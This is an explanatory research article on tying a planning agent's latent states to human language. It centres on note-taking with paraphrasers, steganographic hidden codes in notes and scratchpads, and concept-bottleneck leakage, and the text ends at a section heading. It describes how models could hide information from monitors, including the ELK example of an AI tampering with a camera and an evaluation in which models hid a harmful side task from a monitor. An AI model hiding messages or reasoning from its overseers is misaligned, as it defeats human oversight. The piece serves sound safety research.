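# Tying a planning agent's internal representations to human language

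## How an agent plans in vectors, and where language can be attached

A planning agent is a program that compares the likely results of several courses of action before it takes one. Many such agents now make this comparison using a model learned from data that represents each situation as a vector, a long list of unlabeled numbers. The agent can plan with these vectors, but a person can't tell from looking at them what the agent predicts will happen.

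Several research groups have tried to train the vectors to be expressible in ordinary language, so that people can know, before the agent acts, what it expects to happen. Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, give the example of a household robot that may be about to carry a glass of red wine across a newly carpeted room. They argue that naming the next action is not enough, because "wipe the table" leaves open whether the robot expects objects on the table and what it would do with them. A useful description also covers states, such as where the wine will be and whether it will still be in the glass.

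### Planning in a latent space

Take a plainer errand. A robot has to carry a full cup of water from the kitchen counter to a table. Its camera delivers an image made of a great many pixel values, most of them wallpaper. A network called an encoder compresses the image into a latent state, the vector in which the model holds its current picture of the world. The world model is a second network. It takes the latent state together with a candidate action (roll forward ten centimetres, say) and outputs the latent state that should follow. In the notation of *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), lightly simplified, with o for the image, a for an action, E for the encoder and h for the world model:

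z₀ = E(o₀), z₁ = h(z₀, a₀), z₂ = h(z₁, a₁), and so on.

Only z₀ comes from the camera. The model predicts the rest, and the predicted sequence is called a rollout. To plan, the robot computes rollouts for many candidate action sequences. It scores each one by how close the predicted states come to the latent state of the goal, which it gets by running a picture of the cup on the table through the same encoder. Then it executes the first actions of the best candidate, looks again and repeats. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this among the advantages for robotics, since the robot can compare actions before it physically carries out any of them.

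Rollouts are short at present. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, built world models on five different visual encoders and tested them mainly on simulated manipulation tasks. With rollouts of five control steps, the models reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets five to ten steps ahead, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Poor prediction was not the main cause, because when the researchers replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Rolling out to the target extended the reliable range to at least twenty steps but took more computation. A translated rollout therefore describes only a short stretch of the future, however good the translation is. In the cup example, it would probably show the cup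 leaving the counter but not reaching the table.

How much a person would recognise in a latent state depends on what its designers trained it to do. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without knowing their rules, is an extreme case. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained its internal states to predict the immediate reward, the eventual outcome and the move to play, with no "constraints on the semantics of state". When *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) turned those states back into pictures of boards, some pictures were inaccurate, and pictures from beyond the end of the game were blurred. MuZero still plays at a superhuman level. The cup robot's state could likewise support good decisions about spilling without containing anything that a person would call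 the tilt of the cup.

Language models can work similarly. In latent reasoning, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, the model feeds the vector from its last layer straight back in as the next input, whereas in written reasoning it would first turn that vector into a word. Each vector produces the next, as in a rollout, but the steps are stages of a problem instead of moments in a kitchen. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) call their version an "autoregressive rollout in embedding space".

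### A penalty for states that resist description

Training adjusts the weights of a network so as to lower a number called the loss. For the cup robot, the loss might measure how far the predicted latent states lie from the ones that the camera later delivers. Regularisation adds a second term, a penalty that pushes the network towards a property that the task alone does not demand. MuZero's loss has such a term. To the errors in reward, outcome and move, Schrittwieser and colleagues add c‖θ‖², a constant times the summed squares of all the weights, which keeps the weights small. With language in that role, the general form is

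L = L_task + λ·L_text

where L_text is high when the right text is hard to produce from the latent state. A common choice is cross-entropy. A translator reads the state z and assigns a probability to each word w of a correct description, given the words before it, and the loss adds up the negative logarithms:

L_text = −Σ log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, z)

Suppose the rollout ends with water on the floor. If the translator gives the word "spills" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6, which strongly pushes the parameters being trained to change.

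Once training has settled, lowering L_text a little further would raise L_task by about λ times as much. When λ is close to zero, the text term affects only the choice between latent states that serve the task about equally well, so the robot plans much as it would have without it. When λ is very large, training gives up accuracy on the task to make the states easier to describe, and the descriptions begin to limit how finely the state distinguishes situations. If they only call the cup "level" or "tilted", little in the text term keeps a tilt of three degrees apart from one of six, although the difference may determine whether water spills. The value of λ alone doesn't show how strong the constraint is, because the two losses are on different scales, and a λ of 10 can be a mild constraint in one system and a severe one in another. The text term can also help with the task by making the model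 represent a feature, such as how full the cup is, that it would have taken a long time to learn from the task loss alone.

### Where the words go in

The most cautious way to attach language is a readout, a translator from latent states to text whose training does not change those states. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, built one for a real robot arm whose tasks included picking up a cup. They trained a world model of the Dreamer family (which Barker and Leonetti also use, with a translation loss added) on about 300 recorded runs per task and froze it. Then they fine-tuned a language model to narrate the futures it imagined for each candidate plan. By their own marking, 87% of the cup narrations were correct, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, which was given pictures decoded from the same kind of imagined futures. That gap somewhat overstates the advantage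 of using latent states, since GPT-4o had no training on these tasks and reached only 61% on real footage.

The language model read the narrations to choose among six plans. When the instruction was to serve a guest a cup of water, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials, both with this method and with a classifier that judged the latent states directly. Wu and colleagues then told the system that oil covered the handle. The version with narrations still succeeded in 80% of trials, but the version with the classifier dropped to zero. The classifier had learned what counted as success under the old instruction, and it had no input for the new information. Each condition had only twenty trials, but chance does not easily explain a difference of that size.

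If the error in the text also flows back through the translator into the encoder and the world model, it changes the latent states themselves. The readout has then become a translation loss, a training penalty on states from which the right text cannot be produced. In code the difference can be a single line, and Barker and Leonetti trained their system both ways. The robot still plans from the vectors, and if someone switched the translator off after training, the cup would travel by the same route. L_text penalises a state for lacking what the description mentions but not for holding anything else, so a robot could score perfectly on this loss while its plan depended on something that no description ever covered.

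A text bottleneck deals with that surplus by force. The system turns the latent state into text, throws the state away and builds a new one from the text alone:

z′ = R(T(z))

T converts the latent state to text, and R converts the text to z′, the only state the planner receives. If the text omits that the cup is full, the robot has to plan without that information. Of the three arrangements, this one interferes most with the latent state, because it replaces the state at one point and, through training, also favours earlier states that can be converted to text and back with little loss. The new risk is that training may encode information in the text in a form that people can't read, since everything the task needs must now pass through the text and the task loss doesn't require the text to be readable.

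### Why discrete symbols are not yet words

Words are discrete, but converting an agent's continuous latent state into discrete symbols does less to connect it to language than one might hope, as Latplan, a planning system whose first version dates from 2018, shows. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), Asai, Kajino and colleagues gave it unlabelled pairs of images that showed legal moves in puzzles, such as a photograph cut into sliding tiles. A network learned to compress each image into a string of bits and to rebuild the image from the string. Latplan treated each bit as a true or false proposition and passed the result to a conventional planner, which searched for a route from the first image to the goal. In one case it found an optimal plan of 14 steps for a fifteen-tile puzzle.

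The plan was entirely symbolic, but nobody could read it. Its propositions were named z0 to z199. One action's conditions included z36 being true and z16 being false, and its effects included making z60 true and z87 false. The network had learned what each bit stood for during training, without human concepts to guide it, so Asai and colleagues had to decode every step back into an image to show people the plan. In the basic version, some bits also flipped at random between nearly identical images, and the researchers had to devise countermeasures.

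Asai and colleagues define a symbol as a name together with a referent, the thing the name stands for. Latplan's symbols had both, but the referents were a problem. In a Latplan for the kitchen, z41 might be true whenever the cup is more than half full and the lamp is on, which helps to reconstruct the image but is useless as vocabulary. The same paper uses a term from the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, "parasitic", for systems that only ground symbols given to them by humans. Being parasitic would have been a defect in Latplan, which was meant to work without human modelling. For reading a robot's plan, it is close to a requirement, because the referents have to be ones that people already share. The same issue arises in language models. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) converts the vectors of latent reasoning into discrete tokens, but still needs an auxiliary decoder to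 make them easier to interpret.

### How a translation can mislead

Even when English words replace z41, a translation can be good in one respect and bad in another. Adequacy is how much of the original state can be recovered from its translation. "The robot carries a cup" has low adequacy if the state also held the water level and the route, while "the robot carries a cup, full to the brim, over the carpet" has more. Fluency is how closely a translation resembles text that people write. "Cup brim brim carpet left" has almost no fluency, though a trained network might be able to rebuild the state from it rather well. A fluent but inadequate translation is more dangerous for readers, because they have no reason to suspect a smooth sentence about the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues saw this when the comparison systems reported that the gripper held a bag of chips by the edge, although it held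 the middle.

A hidden code is information in a text that the network reading it can use but a human reader can't see. Suppose the text reads "carries the cup carefully" whenever the robot will cross the carpet and "carries the cup with care" whenever it will take the hallway. The network can learn to infer the route from the wording, while a person sees two phrases with the same meaning. One countermeasure is a paraphraser, a model that rewords text while keeping its meaning. If it swaps the two phrases at random, the network can no longer infer the route from which one appears.

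Semantic drift is a slower process, in which a model's use of words moves away from human use as it trains for a task. The robot might at first write "steady" only when the water hardly moves. If training then rewards quick deliveries, many small updates can lead it to use the word for runs on which the water slops about and nearly spills, while the owner still reads it in the old sense. A frozen decoder is meant to prevent this. It is a language model that must turn the latent states into text, and because its weights are fixed, training can change the states but not how the decoder puts them into words.

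In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds, including facts that no camera shows. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by searching for actions whose predicted video looks good, and some of those actions tamper with the camera so that the diamond seems safe when it is gone. Training on cases that people can label correctly could produce either a direct translator, which puts the model's own state into human terms, or a human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude from the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses these terms for the problem.

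For the cup robot, the two would differ if its world model had detected, from how the water level fell, a hairline crack that no onlooker could see. Hoagy's 2022 post *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, listed on GreaterWrong's *eliciting latent knowledge* page, approaches the problem through a text bottleneck, in which an agent takes notes and a paraphraser rewords them.

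## An agent made to take notes that are then paraphrased

Hoagy Cunningham entered his note-taking design in a contest that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, held in early 2022 for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). The judges grouped Cunningham's with fifteen others that shared the strategy of training the reporter, the component that describes the model's knowledge to people, so that its descriptions are useful to another AI. In Cunningham's design, which he expanded in March 2022, the other AI is the agent itself, which writes notes about its latent state and then has to continue planning from them.

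As with any text bottleneck, training on the task rewards complete notes, whether or not people can read them. Most of the design is meant to make them readable.

### Writing the state down and rebuilding it

Cunningham assumes an agent like MuZero, as his summary in *Note-taking without hidden messages* explains. During training, each step of a rollout carries some probability of an interruption. The latent state then goes through a text bottleneck, with T writing the text and R rebuilding the state as before, except that a paraphraser, P, rewords the text in between. The rollout continues from the result:

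z′ = R(P(T(z)))

Suppose the cup robot has imagined itself halfway to the table. T writes, "The robot is near the table with a full cup. A chair blocks the left side." P returns, "There's a chair in the way on the left. Close to the table, the robot is holding a cup with no room for more water." R has to rebuild the scene from P's version. If T had left out the chair, the next imagined steps might go through it, and the resulting error would train T to mention chairs.

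The interruptions stop when training ends. In use, the agent plans from its ordinary vectors while T writes notes as a live display. This way, the agent doesn't have to plan from states that have lost information. But the bottleneck shapes the latent states only during training, so anything the notes omit can still affect the plan.

T's raw output is a string of bits, which can be any length, but longer strings are penalized more. A fixed code then turns the bits into text, mapping common strings to likely text. File compression relies on the same principle. Suppose that after the words "the cup is", a language model gives "full" a probability of 1/2, "empty" 1/4 and "cracked" 1/8. A matching code would use 0 for "full", 10 for "empty" and 110 for "cracked", so that a word of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. With a code like this, the length penalty discourages unusual statements as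 well as long ones. Cunningham included the code to make training easier. He expected that a very capable agent could do without it, because learning to write grammatical English would be easy for such an agent.

The code guarantees only fluency, since it turns any string of bits into plausible English. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, describe much the same device as a sophisticated form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. A sender runs the secret message through a code based on a language model's word probabilities, and the result is statistically indistinguishable from the model's normal output. Without a paraphraser, Cunningham's agent would therefore have a built-in way to hide messages in its notes.

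To make the paraphraser, Cunningham would fine-tune a language model to return a random text that a person would judge to have the same meaning as the original, in any style or structure. People would also do some of the rewording, so that the agent couldn't learn to exploit the model's quirks. Ideally, the paraphraser could also turn a sentence into a picture or video with the same content.

### Giving the notes human meanings

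Paraphrasing alone allows a private language. T could write "the cup is full" whenever the robot should go left. Every rewording would still mention a full cup, and R could learn to turn left when it reads about one. Cunningham conceded that at this stage the text would only be an oddly constrained latent space.

His remedy is to train the same networks on material that people have already described, such as captioned images and video. A model learning to predict video, for instance, could receive a written description of the coming frames. Trainers could also block one of the agent's sensors and describe in the notes what it would have shown. If they cover the robot's camera and write that a chair stands on the left, the robot avoids the chair only if R interprets the sentence as its writer meant it. This trains R directly, and T then has to adapt because R will interpret T's notes using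 the vocabulary it learned from people.

The captions therefore make the words mean what a human reader takes them to mean, but they cover only what people can describe. Someone can caption a chair but not a hairline crack that nobody can see, yet facts like the crack were the reason for the contest. Cunningham's best case is an action that no human would think of but whose result is simple to describe, such as the diamond disappearing from the vault. The agent might have learned the word "disappear" from cases in which someone carried the diamond away. Cunningham hoped it would use the same word if the diamond disappeared by some exotic means, but acknowledged that it might not.

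The paraphraser also rejects text that is irrelevant to the task or incomprehensible, and replaces it with a fixed sentence. If T writes about the weather on Mars, R learns only that T wrote something irrelevant, which conveys at most one bit of information. This keeps the notes close to the uses of language that the captions cover.

There may be no words for some of what the agent represents. Cunningham considered penalising plans that the agent describes poorly, but he expected this to reduce the agent's capability more and more. He proposed instead to let T send R a few "free bits", which are not language, along with the text. Training should fill them with the most useful information that T can't put into words. In the kitchen, one bit might come to indicate that the water is sloshing in time with the robot's steps and that one more step will spill it. Researchers could study when the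 bit is on, agree on a term for it and add it to the shared vocabulary.

Free bits are a hidden channel, but the designers open it deliberately and know where it is and how big it is. Three bits distinguish at most eight cases. Naming the bits may still be as hard as naming Latplan's propositions.

### How much gets past the paraphraser

A rough calculation shows how much hidden information paraphrasing can remove. If a note has ten sentences, each with 16 equally natural wordings, T's choice of wording can convey log₂ 16 = 4 bits per sentence. T can therefore hide 40 bits in the note, enough to pick out one message from about a trillion, without changing what a person would understand. If P then replaces each sentence with a wording drawn uniformly from the 16, regardless of which one T chose, the wordings R receives are statistically independent of T's choices of wording, and the hidden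 capacity is zero.

Real paraphrasers sometimes copy. Suppose P leaves a sentence unchanged one time in ten, draws uniformly from all 16 wordings the other nine times, and gives R no way to tell which happened. T's wording reaches R with probability 0.1 + 0.9/16 = 0.15625, and each of the other 15 wordings turns up with probability 0.9/16 = 0.05625. The information that gets through is the original 4 bits minus R's remaining uncertainty:

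4 + 0.15625 log₂ 0.15625 + 15 × 0.05625 log₂ 0.05625 ≈ 0.08 bits per sentence

The whole note now carries about 0.8 bits instead of 40. If R could recognise the copied sentences, say because P always tidies the punctuation when it rewords, each sentence would carry 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 bits on average, five times as much. The agent could also send the original 40 bits by writing about 500 sentences with suitable error correction, but the length penalty discourages this. The leaks don't add up from one note to the next, because each interruption erases what R gathered from earlier notes unless T writes it down again.

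Paraphrasing does not remove a code carried by the choice of facts. If ten facts about the kitchen are true and relevant and T mentions three, it has 120 possible selections, so its choice can carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits. P has to preserve the selection, because replacing the chair with the water level would change the note's meaning. A person who reads the note sees three true statements and has no reason to suspect a code. Designers could require T to report all ten facts every time, but there are far more than ten facts to report in a real kitchen.

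### Notes about things nobody can check

The judges at the Alignment Research Center raised a harder objection to this whole family of proposals, starting from simple steganography, in which a reporter varies its phrasing or gives arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. They thought such channels were essentially always available, so proposals that failed because of them earned only an honourable mention. Paraphrasing addresses the variation in phrasing, and requiring consistent answers makes it harder to invent them one at a time.

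The remaining possibility is a code that uses "flexible degrees of freedom". Someone who has seen what the camera recorded will still consider many worlds possible, some more likely than others. The reporter can choose which of those worlds to describe according to its secret message, and then describe that world consistently. Every sentence is plausible, and the paraphraser preserves the whole description.

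The capacity of this code depends on how uncertain people are. Suppose the robot's owner can't see whether the hallway door is open, whether the floor slopes under the carpet, or whether the cup has a crack, and gives even odds on each. A note that answers all three questions can carry three bits. If the owner is instead 90% sure of each answer, and the notes must give the unlikely answer only as often as the owner would expect, the capacity falls to about 1.4 bits.

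The judges' extreme example was the dark side of the moon, about which a reporter could write anything. Cunningham's paraphraser would reject that as irrelevant. But when someone may have tampered with the sensors, many unobserved details are relevant, including whether tampering has occurred. The agent might then write "Nobody has touched the camera" to transmit a bit, and the owner would read a false statement about exactly what they wanted to know. The judges granted that a code like this might not be computationally feasible. They thought the objection required a substantial extra pessimistic assumption, and they gave prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated.

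Krakovna, Varma and Kumar acknowledged the same limit in *ELK contest submission*, a prize-winning entry in the same group. Penalizing the entropy (unpredictability) of the reporter's output would discourage arbitrary answers, but it doesn't solve the general problem.

In reply, Cunningham proposed training several agents and exchanging their notes, so that one agent's R has to read what another agent's T wrote. The agents would share the ordinary meanings of words because they learned from the same human language, but they'd have no common reason to use "the hallway door is open" as a code for "go faster". A message in one agent's private code would make no sense to another agent. He expected the agents' codes to converge eventually if they kept training together, so exchanging notes reduces the hidden information but doesn't eliminate it. His follow-up post compares the notes of two networks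 instead.

He also argued that the task would lead the agent to put the most important information into plain words. That's plausible for the chair and the full cup, which the planner needs and the captions cover. It is much less plausible for facts that people care about but that don't affect the loss. If the agent's training depends only on what the camera shows, whether a diamond is really behind the picture doesn't affect the loss, so the agent could use a sentence about the diamond to store other information with little effect on the loss.

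### Whether the rebuilt state is the same kind of state

Cunningham had another worry about R. Going through text might always lose so much information that the agent develops a separate way of operating after an interruption, doing what it can from a crude state. The notes would then contain what the agent needs in that mode. They could reveal little about the detailed states behind its best plans, which are the only states it uses after training.

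One answer he gave was to train the rebuilt state to match the state the world model would have produced without the interruption, which is a kind of round-trip loss. He didn't think a separate mode would be stable under that training. But the information in the notes limits how closely the states can match. If the loss is the squared distance between the two states, R's best output is the average of all the states that fit the note. When the note doesn't give the robot's route, R averages passing the chair on the left with passing it on the right, and the result may not correspond to any situation.

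Cunningham accepted some loss of this kind. He thought notes would keep the large, discrete facts and drop the long tail of small probabilities, and that the design could be useful even if the agent planned poorly from notes. The proposal did not include an experiment, so how poorly the agent would plan is unknown. Cunningham thought that even a demonstration in a simple setting might be very difficult.

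### Experiments on paraphrased reasoning

The closest evidence comes from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a scratchpad, is also a note from a model to itself, and researchers can test whether the model needs the exact wording.

In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Fabien Roger (2025) had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematical scratchpads from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version before training by reward, to produce the original scratchpads and another to produce the paraphrases. If the reasoning relied on a code in the originals that paraphrasing destroyed, the model trained on the paraphrases should have done worse. The two models' scores were very close on 1,500 samples from MATH, a set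 of competition problems.

Roger also estimated how much a code could be contributing. Assuming that paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any code, he calculated that the code could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about seven percentage points, which implies a gap of around 1.4 points. Having a scratchpad at all added more than fifty points. He called the estimate rough, partly because a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of those fifty points, in which case there could be more hidden reasoning than the estimate suggests.

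Several variations of the experiment support his reading, though some are ambiguous. The model performed poorly when it was trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering or to leave the scratchpad empty, so the scratchpad does more than give the model extra time to compute. Deleting 5% of the words at random before training hurt a smaller model slightly, and deleting 20% hurt it much more. The effect did not differ significantly between original and paraphrased scratchpads. Paraphrasing a scratchpad in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, gave slightly worse results. That could be because it broke a code in the text or because it made the text harder to imitate.

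Roger's main test differs from note-taking because nobody rewords the text while the model is thinking. He briefly explored a version closer to note-taking, in which a paraphraser rewrites each paragraph before the model continues. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7% even without paraphrasing, so a drop with paraphrasing would have been hard to interpret. Cunningham's agent would avoid this problem because it trains with the paraphraser from the start.

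The *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a repeat of Roger's procedure on a much stronger model. Anthropic used 11,000 mathematical transcripts and a newer paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that made it copy long passages less often. The two fine-tuned versions again performed very similarly, this time on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per question. Anthropic concluded that people can likely understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its scratchpads in mathematics. The test used a snapshot of the model taken before training ended but after most of the training by reward.

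Both tests work only if the paraphraser destroys codes, and Anwar and colleagues checked whether paraphrasers do. They fine-tuned a language model on two jobs, which correspond closely to T and R. In the first, the model summarised a loan application while encoding the applicant's nationality in the summary by a set rule. In the second, it accepted or rejected the application from the encoded summary. The researchers tried six codes, some in the formatting, some in the choice of words and some in the content. One formatting code used capital letters in the headings for English applicants and lower case for Welsh ones. A mild paraphraser failed to remove five of the six codes. A more aggressive one weakened the codes, but it also damaged information relevant to the decision in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code.

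Equal scores in a test like Roger's may therefore mean either that there was no code or that the code survived paraphrasing, and a gap may mean that the paraphraser damaged honest content. The loan experiment shows that a paraphraser can't be assumed to work, and it makes the calculation based on uniform rewording look optimistic for note-taking. It doesn't suggest that Claude's scratchpads contain codes, because the researchers taught their model each code on purpose.

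The same researchers propose measuring hidden information by its use. They compare how much a text improves the decisions of its intended reader with how much it improves those of an equally capable reader who doesn't know the code. The normalised difference is

gap = 1 − (outsider's gain / intended reader's gain)

In a task about tracking coin flips, researchers trained a model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. An outsider got only 8% of the benefit that the intended reader got from the text, a gap of 0.92. The researchers then trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the intended reader's answers, and it almost closed the gap by making the text more useful to the outsider. Such a paraphraser translates a code instead of scrambling it, which would suit a note-taker well, but it can only translate codes that matter for the task used to compare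 the two readers.

In another loan experiment, summaries influenced decisions without containing a code in this sense. Nationality determined the correct answers in the data, and the researchers trained a model to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants without mentioning nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy when deciding from the summaries alone, compared with the 70% it would have reached by following the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses. An untrained model could extract at least as much from the tone, so the gap wasn't positive. A person skimming one summary could still miss the signal, and a faithful paraphraser would keep the tone.

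### From written reasoning to latent states

Other recent findings about hidden reasoning are less reassuring for a note-taker than they sound. *NEST* (2026) tested 34 models and found that current frontier models could not work through a problem in secret while writing ordinary text about something else. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) compared three ways of bringing out the behaviour and found that models learn to hide a known message more easily than to reason in hidden form. Cunningham's agent only needs to hide a message, because it reasons in vectors and uses the text just to carry the result from T to R.

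The starting points also differ. Claude learned what words mean from a huge amount of human writing before any training by reward, and Anthropic tried to keep the content of Opus 4.6's scratchpads from influencing the reward. T and R would train together, so if T began to use a word in a new way, R could adapt to it. Their training would also penalize every bit, whereas Roger's scratchpads had generous length limits. Roger agreed that the experiment would be worth repeating with tighter limits, since a compact code is more useful when space is short. Similar scores with and without paraphrasing show that a fluent model with plenty of room didn't come to depend on its wording in mathematics, but an agent under a length penalty, whose states began as unlabelled vectors, might behave differently.

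Tests of visible text also can't detect what a model leaves out. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the model had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its written thinking in 74% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 26%. This is compatible with the paraphrase test, which found no sign of a code in Opus 4.6's mathematical reasoning, because a model can write in plain language and still leave part of its computation unwritten. Tests of the note-taking agent's notes would have the same limit after training, when the agent again plans from states that don't pass through the notes.

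Cunningham's architecture would allow a more direct test than any of these. Researchers could have the agent plan from its original state z, from R(T(z)) without paraphrasing, and from R(P(T(z))) with it. The drop in performance from the first condition to the second would measure what the text failed to carry. Any further drop in the third would reflect both dependence on the wording and damage from the paraphraser. To separate these two effects, researchers could give people the notes before and after paraphrasing and ask them the same questions about the kitchen.

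## Removing hidden information by comparing separately trained encoders

Cunningham's idea of exchanging notes between agents assumes that the agents share the meanings of English words but not a hidden code. In *Note-taking without hidden messages* (April 2022), he based a training penalty on this assumption. Two agents that observe the same kitchen should agree on the human content of their notes and differ in the rest, so training could suppress whatever they don't share.

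### The penalty and the checkpoints

The agents start from different random weights and learn from somewhat different data. Each learns to take notes, and its notes come to mix plain English with a code of its own. The trainers then save a copy of each network, called a checkpoint, and change the objective. Both agents receive the same observation. When agent 1 writes a note m about it, the loss is roughly

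L(m) = −(ln p̂₁(m) + ln p₂(m))

Here p₂(m) is the probability that agent 2 would have written the same text, and p̂₁(m) is the probability that agent 1's own checkpoint would have. Agent 2 trains against agent 1 in the same way. Cunningham wanted the penalty to apply to individual parts of a note, so that one strange phrase would raise the loss even if the sentences around it were ordinary. After a while the agents go back to learning the task, the trainers save new checkpoints, and the cycle repeats.

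Suppose both networks give "the cup is full" a probability of 0.5. The penalty for the phrase is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Agent 1 then adds "the lamp is humming" as its signal for turning left. Agent 1's checkpoint also gives that phrase a probability of 0.5, but agent 2 gives it 0.001, so its penalty is 0.7 + 6.9 = 7.6. Longer notes get larger penalties anyway, so leaving out the lamp phrase lowers the penalty most.

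The checkpoint term matters if agent 2 has its own signal for turning left, say "the floor looks dry". With p₂ alone, agent 1 could lower its loss by adopting that phrase, and the two would then share a code. Because agent 1's checkpoint gives the phrase a low probability, the loss penalizes agent 1 about as much for adopting agent 2's code as for keeping its own. A code avoids the penalty only if both agents happened to develop it independently.

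Simply training the two agents to plan from each other's notes would help only briefly, because their codes would converge, as Cunningham had expected. At first agent 2 can use "the cup is full" but not the lamp, which favours plain English. Using the lamp would lower the task loss, so further training teaches agent 2 what the lamp stands for. The initial advantage can't be repeated, because by then the agents have learned each other's codes.

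Cunningham also worried that once the penalty stops, a few updates on the task could bring the code back. The penalty makes the coded phrase unlikely, but it may leave intact most of the mechanism that produced it. He considered applying the penalty and the task loss at the same time, with regular updates to the checkpoints, so that the code would have no chance to return. The designers would have to balance the two losses, though, and frequent updates weaken the checkpoint term, because a code that spreads slowly from one agent to the other is soon part of the checkpoint too.

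### Eight autoencoders and strings of digits

Cunningham planned to try the idea on pictures of faces and then on simple games. By October 2022, he and Misha Wagner had run a smaller experiment, the start of a research agenda they called distilled representations. They used autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder rebuilds it, much like T and R in the note-taking agent. The inputs were strings of 2N random binary digits, and the encoder could pass on only N numbers. One loss term measured errors in the rebuilt string. A second pulled the N numbers towards the first N digits, which gave those digits a fixed, readable place, as captions do for words.

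Training satisfied both terms. The encoders copied the first half of the string almost exactly and hid the second half in small deviations from those digits. A 1 might be encoded as 0.95 if the corresponding hidden digit was 0, and as 1.05 if it was 1. Someone reading the numbers would see only a slightly inexact copy of the first half.

Cunningham and Wagner trained eight such autoencoders and froze the decoders. They then trained new encoders from scratch, choosing a decoder at random for each batch of strings, so an encoder could no longer fit its deviations to a particular decoder. The new encoders still quickly learned to convey the first half, but the error on the second half was close to, and often higher than, that of a decoder with no information about it. The method also worked when fewer than one in fifty training cases showed the preferred place for the digits, but it failed in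 other set-ups, such as when the encoders were too weak.

Random digits make the central assumption almost true by construction, because nothing in the data connects a hidden digit with one number more than with another. If N is 4 and each number hides one digit, there are 24 ways to pair digits with numbers and 16 ways to choose the directions of the deviations, which makes 384 equally good codes. Eight autoencoders will rarely learn the same one. Real data is less symmetrical, and Cunningham and Wagner listed as a risk that networks might converge on the same unreadable code.

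### Named concepts that carry extra information

Cunningham tested the assumption on real images using concept bottleneck models, networks that must predict through concepts that people have named. They resemble a text bottleneck with a fixed list of phrases. The usual dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as a spotted wing. The front half of the network gives each phrase a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the back half predicts the species from those scores. A loss on the scores trains each one to match its human label.

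The scores can still contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose the score for "red wing" is 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both mean yes to a reader, but the back half can use the difference to tell the birds apart, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it early and found that the natural countermeasures didn't fully work. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a score can predict its concept and still encode other information. Similarly, a translation loss doesn't guarantee that a representation encodes nothing beyond its translation.

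Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by how much more a score reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. I is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another), H is entropy, ĉᵢ is the score, cᵢ is the true concept, and y is the answer. With four equally common species, identifying the right one takes 2 bits. If two of the four have red wings, the true concept provides 1 bit. A score with a different value for each species provides both bits, so its leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

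Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of shapes, with different weights on the concept loss, and both named the concepts and the classes almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concepts, one model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short of it. Across six datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, though the weakest correlation was not statistically significant. A greater weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and removing about a third of the concepts usually increased it.

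A low CTL can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, which scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.93 and 0.97, but it may not remove much of the leakage. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the labels for each individual photograph. A simple classifier could name the species 57% of the time from the model's continuous scores and 52% of the time from the rounded scores. Classifiers given the human labels instead reached 37.5% at best. Part of that difference may be legitimate, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and the network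 may detect features that the worker missed. The rest would be a code in which concepts the network reports, and rounding can't remove it, just as a paraphraser can't remove a code in the choice of facts.

### Fine-tuned networks hide information alike

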